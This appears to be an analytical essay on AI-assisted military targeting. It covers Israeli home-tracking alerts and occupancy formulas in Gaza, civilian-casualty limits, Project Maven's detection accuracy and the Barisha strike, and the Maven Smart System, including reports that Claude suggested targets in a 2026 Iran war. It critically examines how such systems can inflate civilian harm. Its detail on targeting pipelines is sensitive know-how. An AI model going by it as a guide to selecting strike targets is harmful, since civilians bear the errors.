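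Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. The software's name, the size of its lists and the way officers used it come from the officers' testimony. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, describes a similar method. When a phone appeared to be near its owner's address, an automated system flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to work out whether they had found a wanted militant. In this account soldiers investigated further after a phone was matched to a house, while in Abraham's a match can lead almost directly to a strike. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied between units, so the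 method may have varied too.

The army's published explanation of its targeting software covers The Gospel and Lavender but does not mention Where's Daddy?. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". That denial leaves open whether the army tracked people to their homes and bombed them there. Human Rights Watch accepts that the laws of war allow attacks on valid military targets at home, as long as the attacker meets all the usual requirements.

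### A phone near an address

The alert is based on a phone's location, and phones in Gaza often changed hands. Comparing that location with the owner's address should catch some of these changes, because a stranger would take the phone to a different house. It cannot detect when a man has left his phone with a brother or son who lives with him, because the relative brings it back to the same address every night.

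A phone's location is often approximate. According to Kingsley, officers without better data estimated a phone's position from the masts that received its signal, and a phone that seems to be in one neighbourhood may be in the next. Even a phone located to within 100 metres could be anywhere in a circle of about three hectares, which in a crowded refugee camp would contain many homes. A man visiting a friend two streets away could easily appear to be at home. Human Rights Watch considers even a phone's GPS data, on its own, too inaccurate for precision attacks.

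Officers had better ways to track a target. They sometimes hacked his phone to listen to the conversations around it, and in some cases could tell which way he was facing and how many floors he had climbed. Seven officials and soldiers told Kingsley that officers often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly when tracking low-ranking militants early in the war.

An army that is unsure of a target's location can look for better information, wait, or bomb a larger area, which endangers everyone living nearby. B. recalled that the army once destroyed four buildings because it knew the target was in one of them. On 17 October 2023 it bombed the al-Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, whose position it knew only roughly. A resident said the attack destroyed 16 to 18 houses. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on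 conversations with 15 intelligence and security officers, found that the army bombed residential areas intensively when it did not know exactly where commanders were hiding underground.

### Seven hours

An alert gives a phone's location at the time the software sends the alert. One source told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., and the officers then learned that he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Another officer said that "many times" the army attacked a house and the target was not there.

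Kingsley describes a similar case from mid-November 2023, when the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Seven hours had passed since intelligence officers last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women but not the money changer, who had left. It is also doubtful that he was a lawful target, because the ICRC's guidance treats someone who only handles an armed group's money as a civilian.

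Nobody knows how often the army struck a home when the target was absent. Three of Abraham's sources said they had witnessed such a case, and *‘NAZA’* (+972 Magazine, 2026), written by the directors of the film *NAZA*, says the target was absent in many cases. But for suspected junior militants, the army had stopped checking after a strike whether it had killed the target. An officer would receive a report that the building had collapsed and move on to the next one.

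The risk that the man has left home grows with every hour of delay. If he has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any given hour, the chance that he is still there after seven hours is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. A commander weighing the strike should then count only 70 per cent of the military advantage of killing him. The expected harm to civilians does not fall in the same way, because his family may well stay behind.

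Article 57 requires a second check where feasible, and one would often have been easy because the software was already tracking the phone. One source said officers sometimes checked again, and at other times reasoned that the man had been in the house within the last few hours, "so you can just bomb".

### Estimating who was inside

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time establishing how many people were in a house before the army bombed it. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, the army largely replaced this work with a calculation:

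people in the house = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood's residents still there

The software estimated how many people lived in a house from the size of the building and a list of its residents. To estimate how many had left, the army used its map of 620 sectors, comparing phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels. If half of a neighbourhood seemed to have left, a house with ten residents counted as having five. The results were not always whole numbers. The sources said that, to save time, the army did not watch the houses to check the estimate.

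The formula assumes that every household left at the same rate and that nobody moved in. Both assumptions fail in a war, when people crowd into the houses that seem safest. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

Crowding makes the estimate less accurate when the army chooses houses by tracking phones. Imagine ten houses that each had ten residents before the war. Half of the 100 people leave, and the other 50 gather in two of the houses, 25 in each. The formula gives five people for every house, which is correct on average because eight are empty. But a tracking alert comes only from a house that someone has entered, so every alert would point to a house with 25 people, for which the formula would still give five.

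The army's strike on the Malaka family's house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, shows how large the error in estimating occupants could be. The target on 16 November 2023 was a tunnel, not a listed person, but Kingsley uses the strike to illustrate the same model. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. By November most of the neighbourhood had left, but dozens of relatives had moved into the house, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside. If a fifth of the neighbourhood had stayed, the formula would have estimated 3.2 occupants. By the brothers' count, the strike killed at least 42 people.

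Officers could sometimes trace the phones of a building's other pre-war residents, which might take more than an hour. This would have been a better check for most houses, but not for this one, because the phone network across Gaza had failed several hours earlier and the relatives who had moved in were not on the list of residents.

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* raises a further doubt because some people, such as young children and some elderly or disabled people, do not usually carry phones. Comparing phone use with pre-war levels partly corrects for this, because young children had no phones before the war either. But the comparison would still undercount the people who stayed behind if they were disproportionately those without phones, which is likely, since elderly and disabled people find it hardest to flee.

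Kingsley reports that, from November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drones to look for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Eleven officers said the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so it had little chance of discovering how wrong the estimates were. The army did not answer Kingsley's questions about the model, but said its methods follow the law.

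Statistics can sometimes be more accurate than direct intelligence. Just Security gives the example of Allied mathematicians in the Second World War, who used serial numbers from captured and damaged tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. But the mathematicians were estimating a national total, while the Israeli army needed the number of people in one particular house, which even a perfect count for the whole neighbourhood would not have given it.

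Just Security concludes that the army broke its duty to take feasible precautions by failing to gather available information before strikes and to test the model afterwards. It expects the army to answer that nothing better was feasible early in the war, and that a rough estimate is better than none. That answer could justify some urgent strikes, but it is a weak defence of a general practice in a territory about 25 miles long that drones watched day and night. An hour or two of drone footage from the evening before could show whether 50 people were going in and out of a supposedly almost empty house, even though a drone cannot count people asleep under a roof.

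### How many deaths an officer could approve

The army compares each estimate with a civilian casualty limit. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the army's leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. This was the highest of four standard levels, which allowed zero, five, ten and 20 civilian deaths. The officers who spoke to Abraham gave slightly different figures and called the limits "collateral damage degrees".

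| Target and period | Reported limit on expected civilian deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many strikes in earlier Gaza wars | Zero, sometimes five, rarely ten or more | Kingsley |
| Any fighter, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | Kingsley |
| Suspected junior militants, first week | 15 | B., in Abraham |
| Suspected junior militants, after the first week | Five, then higher again | B., in Abraham |
| Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to troops, from 5 November 2023 | Ten without special permission | Kingsley |
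| Some Hamas commanders | More than 100, with approval from senior leaders | Kingsley and Abraham |

Another of Abraham's sources, A., gave a somewhat different account, saying that the limit was 20 for most of A.'s service. B. may have been describing a tighter rule for people whom software had marked, or for one operations room.

B. said that the limit of five made it "really difficult for us to attack", because the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. So the limit prevented some strikes, but it applied to the estimated number of people in the house, not the actual number. In a neighbourhood where 40 per cent of the residents seemed to remain, the software would count a house with 12 pre-war residents as 4.8 people, so an officer could approve the strike even if all 12 had stayed.

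The army also capped the total number of civilians that its strikes in Gaza could endanger each day. An order at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October set the cap at 500. Military officials described it to Kingsley as a precaution, while Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 civilians would have reached the cap. The army was hitting about 540 targets a day in the first five days of the war, so the cap allowed an average of less than one endangered civilian per target. The high command removed the cap two days after the order.

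The figures for senior commanders are the most disputed. One source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Nofal. B. said officers knew that they would kill more than 100 civilians in the 2 December strike on the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion. Four officers told Kingsley that the army occasionally allowed strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Ben Kimon (2026), in a Hebrew-language Ynet article on the film *NAZA*, reports that the army firmly rejects the claim, which the film repeats, that it approved strikes that it expected to kill hundreds of civilians. Similar accounts from two news organisations are stronger evidence than an account from one, but because the sources are anonymous, we can't tell whether some of them spoke to both.

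Peter Gersten, a general who was a deputy commander of the US campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, told a US defence magazine in 2021 that the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. For Osama bin Laden, Gersten said, the limit would have been 30. By the officers' accounts, the Israeli army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior member of Hamas. The Israeli army told Kingsley that its war was "hardly comparable" to others, because of the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. Those conditions make civilian deaths harder to avoid, but the law requires commanders to weigh the harm to civilians against the military value of killing the target, and the conditions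 do not increase that value for a junior fighter.

### A fixed limit and the duty to weigh each strike

If a limit only determines who may approve a strike, as the US limits seem to have done, someone still has to weigh the expected harm against the importance of the particular target. Suppose planners expect each of two strikes to kill 12 civilians. One would kill the only engineer who can repair a group's long-range rockets, and the other would kill a recruit who guards a storeroom. An officer who checks only whether the expected deaths are under a limit of 20 would approve both strikes, even though the second is much harder to justify.

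Abraham's sources said the army applied the limits to all suspected junior militants, regardless of rank, age or military importance, and did not weigh each case. A. said in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The IDF's written procedure forbids this and requires an individual assessment of each strike. The army acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October.

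The best evidence for the army's position would be records of strikes that commanders refused as excessive even though they were under the limit. The officers described no such refusals. They may not have seen any, since operational commanders make the final decision later in the process. But C., another of Abraham's sources, said that for junior targets the only question was whether the expected collateral damage allowed the attack.

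The film's title, *NAZA*, is the army's shorthand for collateral damage, and its directors treat the calculation of that damage as proof that the army knew whom it would kill. One interviewee described hearing families through surveillance, with a television on or a baby crying, before clearing the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* replies that an army calculates civilian harm in order to limit it. In it, Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, explains that software can compare directions of attack so that the blast falls on open ground instead of a neighbouring building. Both arguments are partly right. An army cannot comply with proportionality without an estimate, and a commander who uses one to approve a strike cannot claim the expected deaths were unforeseen. The article concludes that the more important dispute is about how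 high the limits were and how reliable the estimates were.

Even if officers weighed each strike carefully, they would not be weighing the total harm. Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. If officers approve 1,000 strikes and expect each to kill ten civilians, they have accepted 10,000 civilian deaths to kill at most 1,000 junior militants, but nobody has had to approve that exchange as a whole. The cap of 500 a day was the only reported rule that addressed the total.

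### Cheap bombs for junior targets

Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs to kill junior militants marked by Lavender. C. said nobody wanted "to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", and that guided bombs were in short supply. An unguided bomb usually brought down a building of a few storeys on its occupants. One source said the army spared junior targets who lived in high-rises because killing them would have required a more expensive bomb that could destroy a single floor.

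The IDF reply that unguided bombs are standard weapons in developed armed forces, that aircraft systems calculate the release point to ensure high precision, and that the clear majority of the munitions they use are guided. The last claim is broadly consistent with a US intelligence estimate, which CNN reported in December 2023, that about 45 per cent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. The estimate covers all strikes, so it does not show which bombs the army used on junior militants.

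Guidance also offers little protection to people in the same house as the target, for whom the size of the bomb matters more than its accuracy. On 10 October 2023 a guided one-ton bomb killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, at his siblings' home. According to his brother, it also killed 20 members of the extended family and flattened all five apartments in the building. Kingsley reports that bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90 per cent of the munitions that Israel dropped in the first two weeks.

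Under Article 57, the choice of bomb depends on what is feasible, and an army that fears a second war may have good reason to save its best ones. The officers said Israel was worried about Hezbollah in Lebanon. But an army that lacks a suitable bomb can also decide not to attack. It is hard to argue that killing a man justifies the deaths of 15 civilians if he is not important enough for a guided bomb.

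### After the first months

Abraham's sources said the mass strikes on suspected junior militants later stopped, partly to save bombs and partly because of American pressure. They also said that software linking people to houses no longer worked well once the army had destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced almost everyone. Kingsley reports that by late January 2024 officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes below that threshold, which was well above the pre-war norm.

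Strikes on individuals at home with their families have continued on a smaller scale. Naharnet's *Family killed in Israeli strike on Gaza City* (2026) describes an overnight attack on the Shati refugee camp in November 2026. Gaza's health ministry said the strike killed Mohammed Majid Abu al-Ouf, the head of internal security in northern Gaza, with his wife and two teenage daughters. The army said it had targeted a Hamas militant and confirmed that he belonged to the internal security services, but how it located him is not public.

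*Israel gives Gaza terrorists choice between dying alone or with family* (Levinsohn, 2026) relays a report that Israeli intelligence officers have phoned men before a strike and told them to leave their families or risk their relatives' lives. Sources counted at least five cases in three months. When the army warned al-Najjar's neighbours before a strike on his house in 2014, everyone escaped, including him. The newer calls are meant to save the family without letting the target escape, and they also allow an officer to hear who is carrying the phone. If the report is accurate, the army can sometimes separate a listed man from his family before it attacks, which makes it harder to argue that killing them together is unavoidable.

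There is much less evidence that Israel has used automatic home alerts in Lebanon or Iran. The best-documented strike on a tracked person in Lebanon is the killing of Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024. *Behind Nasrallah's elimination* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes officers who said they knew where Nasrallah was "every minute" and raced to act before he moved. Israel had watched him for a decade and dropped 83 tons of bombs to kill him. That was close surveillance of one very senior man, whereas officers used Where's Daddy? to wait for any of thousands of people to come home.

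## Project Maven in Syria and Somalia: detecting vehicles and people from the air

SKYNET, Lavender and Where's Daddy? all used data about people, such as their calls and the locations of their phones. The first software from Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in April 2017, instead searched drone video for vehicles, people and other objects, and marked them on the screen for a human operator.

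### What a detection means

Computer vision is software that picks out and names the objects in an image. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a 2026 book about Project Maven, explained it on a Carnegie Endowment podcast using a scene from a James Bond film. As Bond rides a motorbike through a market, the labels "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" pop up on the screen.

A typical detector learns from thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. It then draws boxes on new images, each with a label and a score, and displays those that score above a threshold. The score reflects how closely a patch of the image resembles the labelled examples. A high score for "vehicle" does not show who is inside, and the label "person" covers both fighters and civilians such as farmers.

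This makes a detection much easier to check than a Lavender rating. An operator who looks at the video can often see at once that the software has drawn a box around a rock. But even when the label is correct, someone still has to decide whether the vehicle belongs to the enemy, based on things such as where it is, what it is doing and what is happening nearby.

### From a demonstration to Somalia

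Drew Cukor, a US Marine colonel, conceived Project Maven because the military had more drone footage than people could watch. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to impress Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. Work approved the project and wanted the software in use by the end of the year.

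The team hired small companies as well as Google and Microsoft. Manson told Democracy Now! that one of the small companies, Clarifai, had previously identified objects in wedding pictures. Google did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir later built the project's main platform, the Maven Smart System.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, draws on Manson's reporting that the military introduced the models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Somalia, they went to Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the work of fitting the software into military operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational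 risks of a mistake were lower there, which may have been true for the project but was not true for Somalis living near a target.

The special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes draw their attention to people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

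Manson's book also reports that the first models had a "detection accuracy" below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation. This figure is harder to interpret because it could be the share of the software's boxes that were correct or the share of real objects that it found. A low value would waste operators' time in the first case and leave them unaware of most of what was there in the second.

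Terrain matters because a detector learns the background along with the object. If most of the trucks in its training footage are on pale, open ground, it may rely on the contrast between truck and sand, and perform worse in a village of stone houses and trees. The figures may describe Somalia less well than other places because the first models were trained on Somali footage.

Operators can tolerate low precision if they only want suggestions about where to look. If 60 of 100 boxes are wrong and each takes two seconds to dismiss, the operator loses two minutes. False boxes are a much bigger problem during a raid, when someone may have to decide within moments whether a box marks a threat.

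### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were giving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, a lift home from work at an olive press.

Most US surveillance was directed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for the software's role, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit them. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

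The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but has never released the results. The public did not learn that Maven was involved until Manson's book appeared in 2026, nearly seven years after the strike. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

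On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the survivor is right about who was in it, the fatal mistake was treating it as a threat. A more accurate detector would have made the same detection, and requiring a person to approve the attack would not have helped either, because a person ordered it.

The detection may still have contributed to the deaths. Without it, the men might have driven past unnoticed, although an observer could also have spotted them a minute later. The detection gave the commander another decision to make but no information about who was in the car. If software doubles the number of vehicles a commander knows about during a raid while the time and surveillance available stay the same, he has about half as much of each per vehicle.

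There is a good military reason to want this kind of warning, because a vehicle approaching a raid may be carrying reinforcements or a bomb that could kill the soldiers on the ground. The legal question is what the commander could feasibly find out before attacking. The presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) did not bind him as a treaty rule, because the United States has not ratified the Protocol, and the Pentagon's manual at the time denied that customary law contained such a presumption. But the United States accepts the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions. Being close to a battle at night does not by itself make someone a lawful target, especially on a road that villagers use. The answer depends on what the vehicle was doing, how long the commander had to decide, whether a drone could have followed it for another minute and whether anyone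 tried to warn the driver off. The unreleased review may deal with these points.

If the military's records treat the men as combatants, anyone who uses those records to assess Maven will count Barisha as a success.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. Its researchers built the database from official US statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media and internal military documents (The Intercept, 2020). For the investigation with Shabibi, they compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The first three rows below show figures from Bot Mutiny, and the last row shows deaths per strike, calculated from those figures.

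| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

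Strikes that harmed civilians do not seem to have become deadlier. About nine of the 64 strikes in the earlier period harmed civilians (one in seven), as did at least 31 of the 153 in the later period (just over one in five). That gives roughly 2.7 deaths per harmful strike in the earlier period and at most 2.5 in the later one. Deaths per strike across all strikes rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians.

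Even that change could be due to chance, because the numbers are so small. If 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153 harmed civilians, the share rose by about 6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. The average number of deaths per strike is even less stable, because two or three very deadly strikes could account for all 19 deaths attributed to the higher rate.

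The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a page archived in 2025, gives at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The new analysis counts 104 deaths in two periods that cover only four of those years, so it probably includes some reports with weaker support. Those reports would not distort the comparison if they were equally common in both periods, but they could if growing attention to the strikes led more people to report deaths in the later one.

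Other organisations count far fewer civilian deaths. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites an estimate by New America, a US policy institute, that 219 strikes during President Trump's first term killed between 6 and 31 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 63 strikes and between 0 and 29 reported civilian deaths for 2019 alone. US forces had confirmed only five deaths in the years the archived Airwars page covers.

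### Why the rise cannot be pinned on the software

In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the requirements for strikes there. Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more extensively. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more mistakes without new software.

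A senior Somali security official told The Nation, in *Death From Above*, that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes". A detector would not have fixed that, because it can show three men in a truck but not why they are travelling together.

Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when it affected strikes. The operators disconnected it at first, so any of the 153 later strikes that happened in those weeks took place without its help. Some of the 64 earlier strikes may have taken place under the looser rules, which came into force before the first period ended. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly separate strikes with the software from strikes without it, or the old rules from the new.

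The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to the investigation, this makes it almost impossible to establish the software's role in a large enough sample. With a record for each strike, researchers could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to allow for the possibility that operators used the software in the most difficult cases.

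The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's goals, which included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, but it is equally consistent with a government decision to bomb more.

### The claim that AI makes strikes safer

Maven's supporters have argued from the beginning that it would spare civilians. Clarifai's leaders told Manson that the colonel in charge had persuaded them AI would make warfare more precise and accurate. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who blamed Google's resistance for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, arguing that the civilians would have lived if AI had been added to drone cameras sooner. Another team member argued that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that killed friendly troops in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was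 critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

The argument has some force because human observers make terrible mistakes with drone video. The Pulitzer Center (2023) summarises an investigation into a strike in Somalia in which a US task force mistook a woman and a child for one adult man and killed them. Software that reliably counted people, or told children from adults, might have prevented that attack. It would have helped much less if the crew had counted correctly but been wrong about who the people were.

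The Somali figures do not support the claim that AI had already made strikes safer. If AI had halved the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 30 civilians, not 79. In The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

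That conclusion leaves open the possibility that Maven helped. If the looser rules alone would have doubled the death rate to 0.78 per strike, and the software then cut it by a third, the result would be 0.52, the rate Airwars found. But the software would have to have made a large difference even though it was wrong more than half the time and its users had at first unplugged it. A claim that early Maven saved civilian lives should be supported by examples of strikes that commanders called off because of it.

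Software that makes each strike safer could still increase total civilian deaths if it leads to more strikes. For example, an army that carries out 100 strikes with an average of 0.4 civilian deaths kills 40 civilians. If better software halves that average but helps the army carry out 300 strikes, the total rises to 60. Kraus is similarly concerned that more efficient targeting could encourage commanders to strike more often.

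The models have improved greatly since 2019, so the early figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. But testing the newer models in Somalia has become harder because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and its assessments of civilian harm in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December, compared with Airwars' 153 over two years.

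### Server in the Sky

Israel has put similar software on the drones themselves. Benjakob's June 2026 Haaretz investigation, *AI-powered Israeli drones serve as 'Server in the Sky'*, uses internal military documents to describe a computer that Israeli forces mount on Hermes 450 and Hermes 900 drones, which can also carry missiles. Glenton's strongly critical article about the documents, *Israel’s AI drones hoover up info to prioritise which Palestinians to kill* (2026), quotes Haaretz's description. The software detects and classifies targets, then decides whether to track them or pass them to a command centre, pilots or troops on the ground.

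Another system on the same drones has ten cameras and can film about 80 square kilometres at once, almost a quarter of the area of the Gaza Strip. Analysts can play the video backwards to find where an object came from, which could produce much better evidence than a score. If a truck fires a rocket and the recording shows the truck leaving a warehouse an hour earlier, the analyst has a visible link between the warehouse and the attack, although not proof that the warehouse's owner knew about the attack.

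If cloud blocks one drone's view, or the drone has to dodge a missile, the software can also pass the tracking to another drone. This creates a risk that a single detection does not, because the second drone may pick up a similar white van on the next street. Analysts will then apply everything they believed about the first van to the wrong one. The same mistake can happen when a vehicle disappears under a bridge or two cars pass close together. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how often it happens.

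The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, citing the documents, reports that the drone fleet became a major "target generator" in Gaza and Lebanon, operating at five times its routine intensity. Much of its work was marking targets for ground troops, sometimes only tens of metres from Israeli soldiers. The IDF replied, as it has about its other systems, that AI is only an aid and that a person assesses every strike individually. The defence ministry and Elbit, which makes the drones, declined to comment.

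The IDF's reply is consistent with the documents, which describe software that decides where to send information, not when to fire. By that description, Server in the Sky is decision support. But it also selects what information a soldier sees, a choice that an operator watching a Maven screen could still make for himself. The operator in Somalia could see the whole video and notice something outside the boxes. A soldier who receives only a classified target from a drone may never see what the software left out, such as children who walked into the same building ten minutes earlier.

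## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the US military's best-known decision-support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, whose early software drew boxes around vehicles and people in drone video. The American company Palantir builds the current system, which combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and helps staff choose weapons. US forces relied on it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

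On the first morning of the 2026 Iran war, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. According to US officials, the military had mistaken the school for part of the naval base next door, which the building had once belonged to. Officials and experts still disagree about how much the Maven Smart System contributed.

### From intelligence to a planned strike

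*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with Maven to describe what a modern decision-support system does. Such a system takes in satellite images, sensor reports, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and sometimes social media posts, and links the items that concern the same thing. It then generates suggestions for each user. An officer in charge of artillery might see a list of likely threats, ranked by priority for attack, and the units best placed to attack them. Once someone has made a decision, the software can write the order in the right format and send it to the unit.

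*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging items in a single program. Maven can suggest targets and rank the ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed Maven helped to identify the most important targets in Iran and choose the weapons.

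Maven also uses Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, and accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that it works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives Claude the largest role, saying it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. As with The Gospel, it matters whether the software only points an analyst to a place or proposes a finished target.

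People make decisions at several points. Former military leaders described the process to Albergotti for "deliberate" targets, which planners select in advance. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, maintains a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and a commander then decides whether to attack.

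### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Supporters of Maven often say that it lets 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that first tried the system in August 2020. That test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 Maven had become central to the corps' targeting. The corps developed its methods largely in exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

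An exercise is a good test of how quickly a headquarters can pass a target from an analyst to a gun crew, but not of whether the target is what the file describes, because the organisers set up the targets and already know what they are. The comparison also does not show what the other 1,980 people did in 2003. An army loses little by replacing them if they mostly copied coordinates between computers, but if some were studying fresh photographs, it may have lost a check on its targets.

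In February 2024, a Central Command official acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the software had helped find targets for US strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The strikes in Iraq killed at least one civilian, and the public still does not know whether the software had proposed the target of the strike responsible.

Maven spread quickly afterwards. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that it had 20,000 active users by 2025, and that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. In March 2026, during the Iran war, the Pentagon decided to make it a "program of record", a permanent programme with a place in the long-term budget. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wanted every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September, according to Developments Today.

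### A thousand targets in a day

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the total at 5,500 by 11 March.

| Period from 28 February 2026 | Targets struck | Average per day |
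|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| To 11 March | About 5,500 | 500 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 340 |

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the total of 13,000 for one month instead of 38 days, which would make the average about 430 a day. O'Connor also attributes the first 1,000 to a joint US-Israeli attack, so that figure may include Israeli strikes.

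The software may not have found all these targets. The Decoder's figure of 1,000 targets suggested on the first day matches the number struck, which suggests that people have used one number for both. Many of the early targets were probably fixed sites that had been on Central Command's list for years. As in Gaza, the list eventually ran low, and by July Admiral Cooper of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that it was mostly exhausted.

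The military has not published how many people reviewed the targets, but the following table shows how much time they would have had if each reviewer worked 12 hours in the day and spent all of them reviewing targets.

| Number of reviewers | Time per target, if one person checks it | Time per check, if three people check it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
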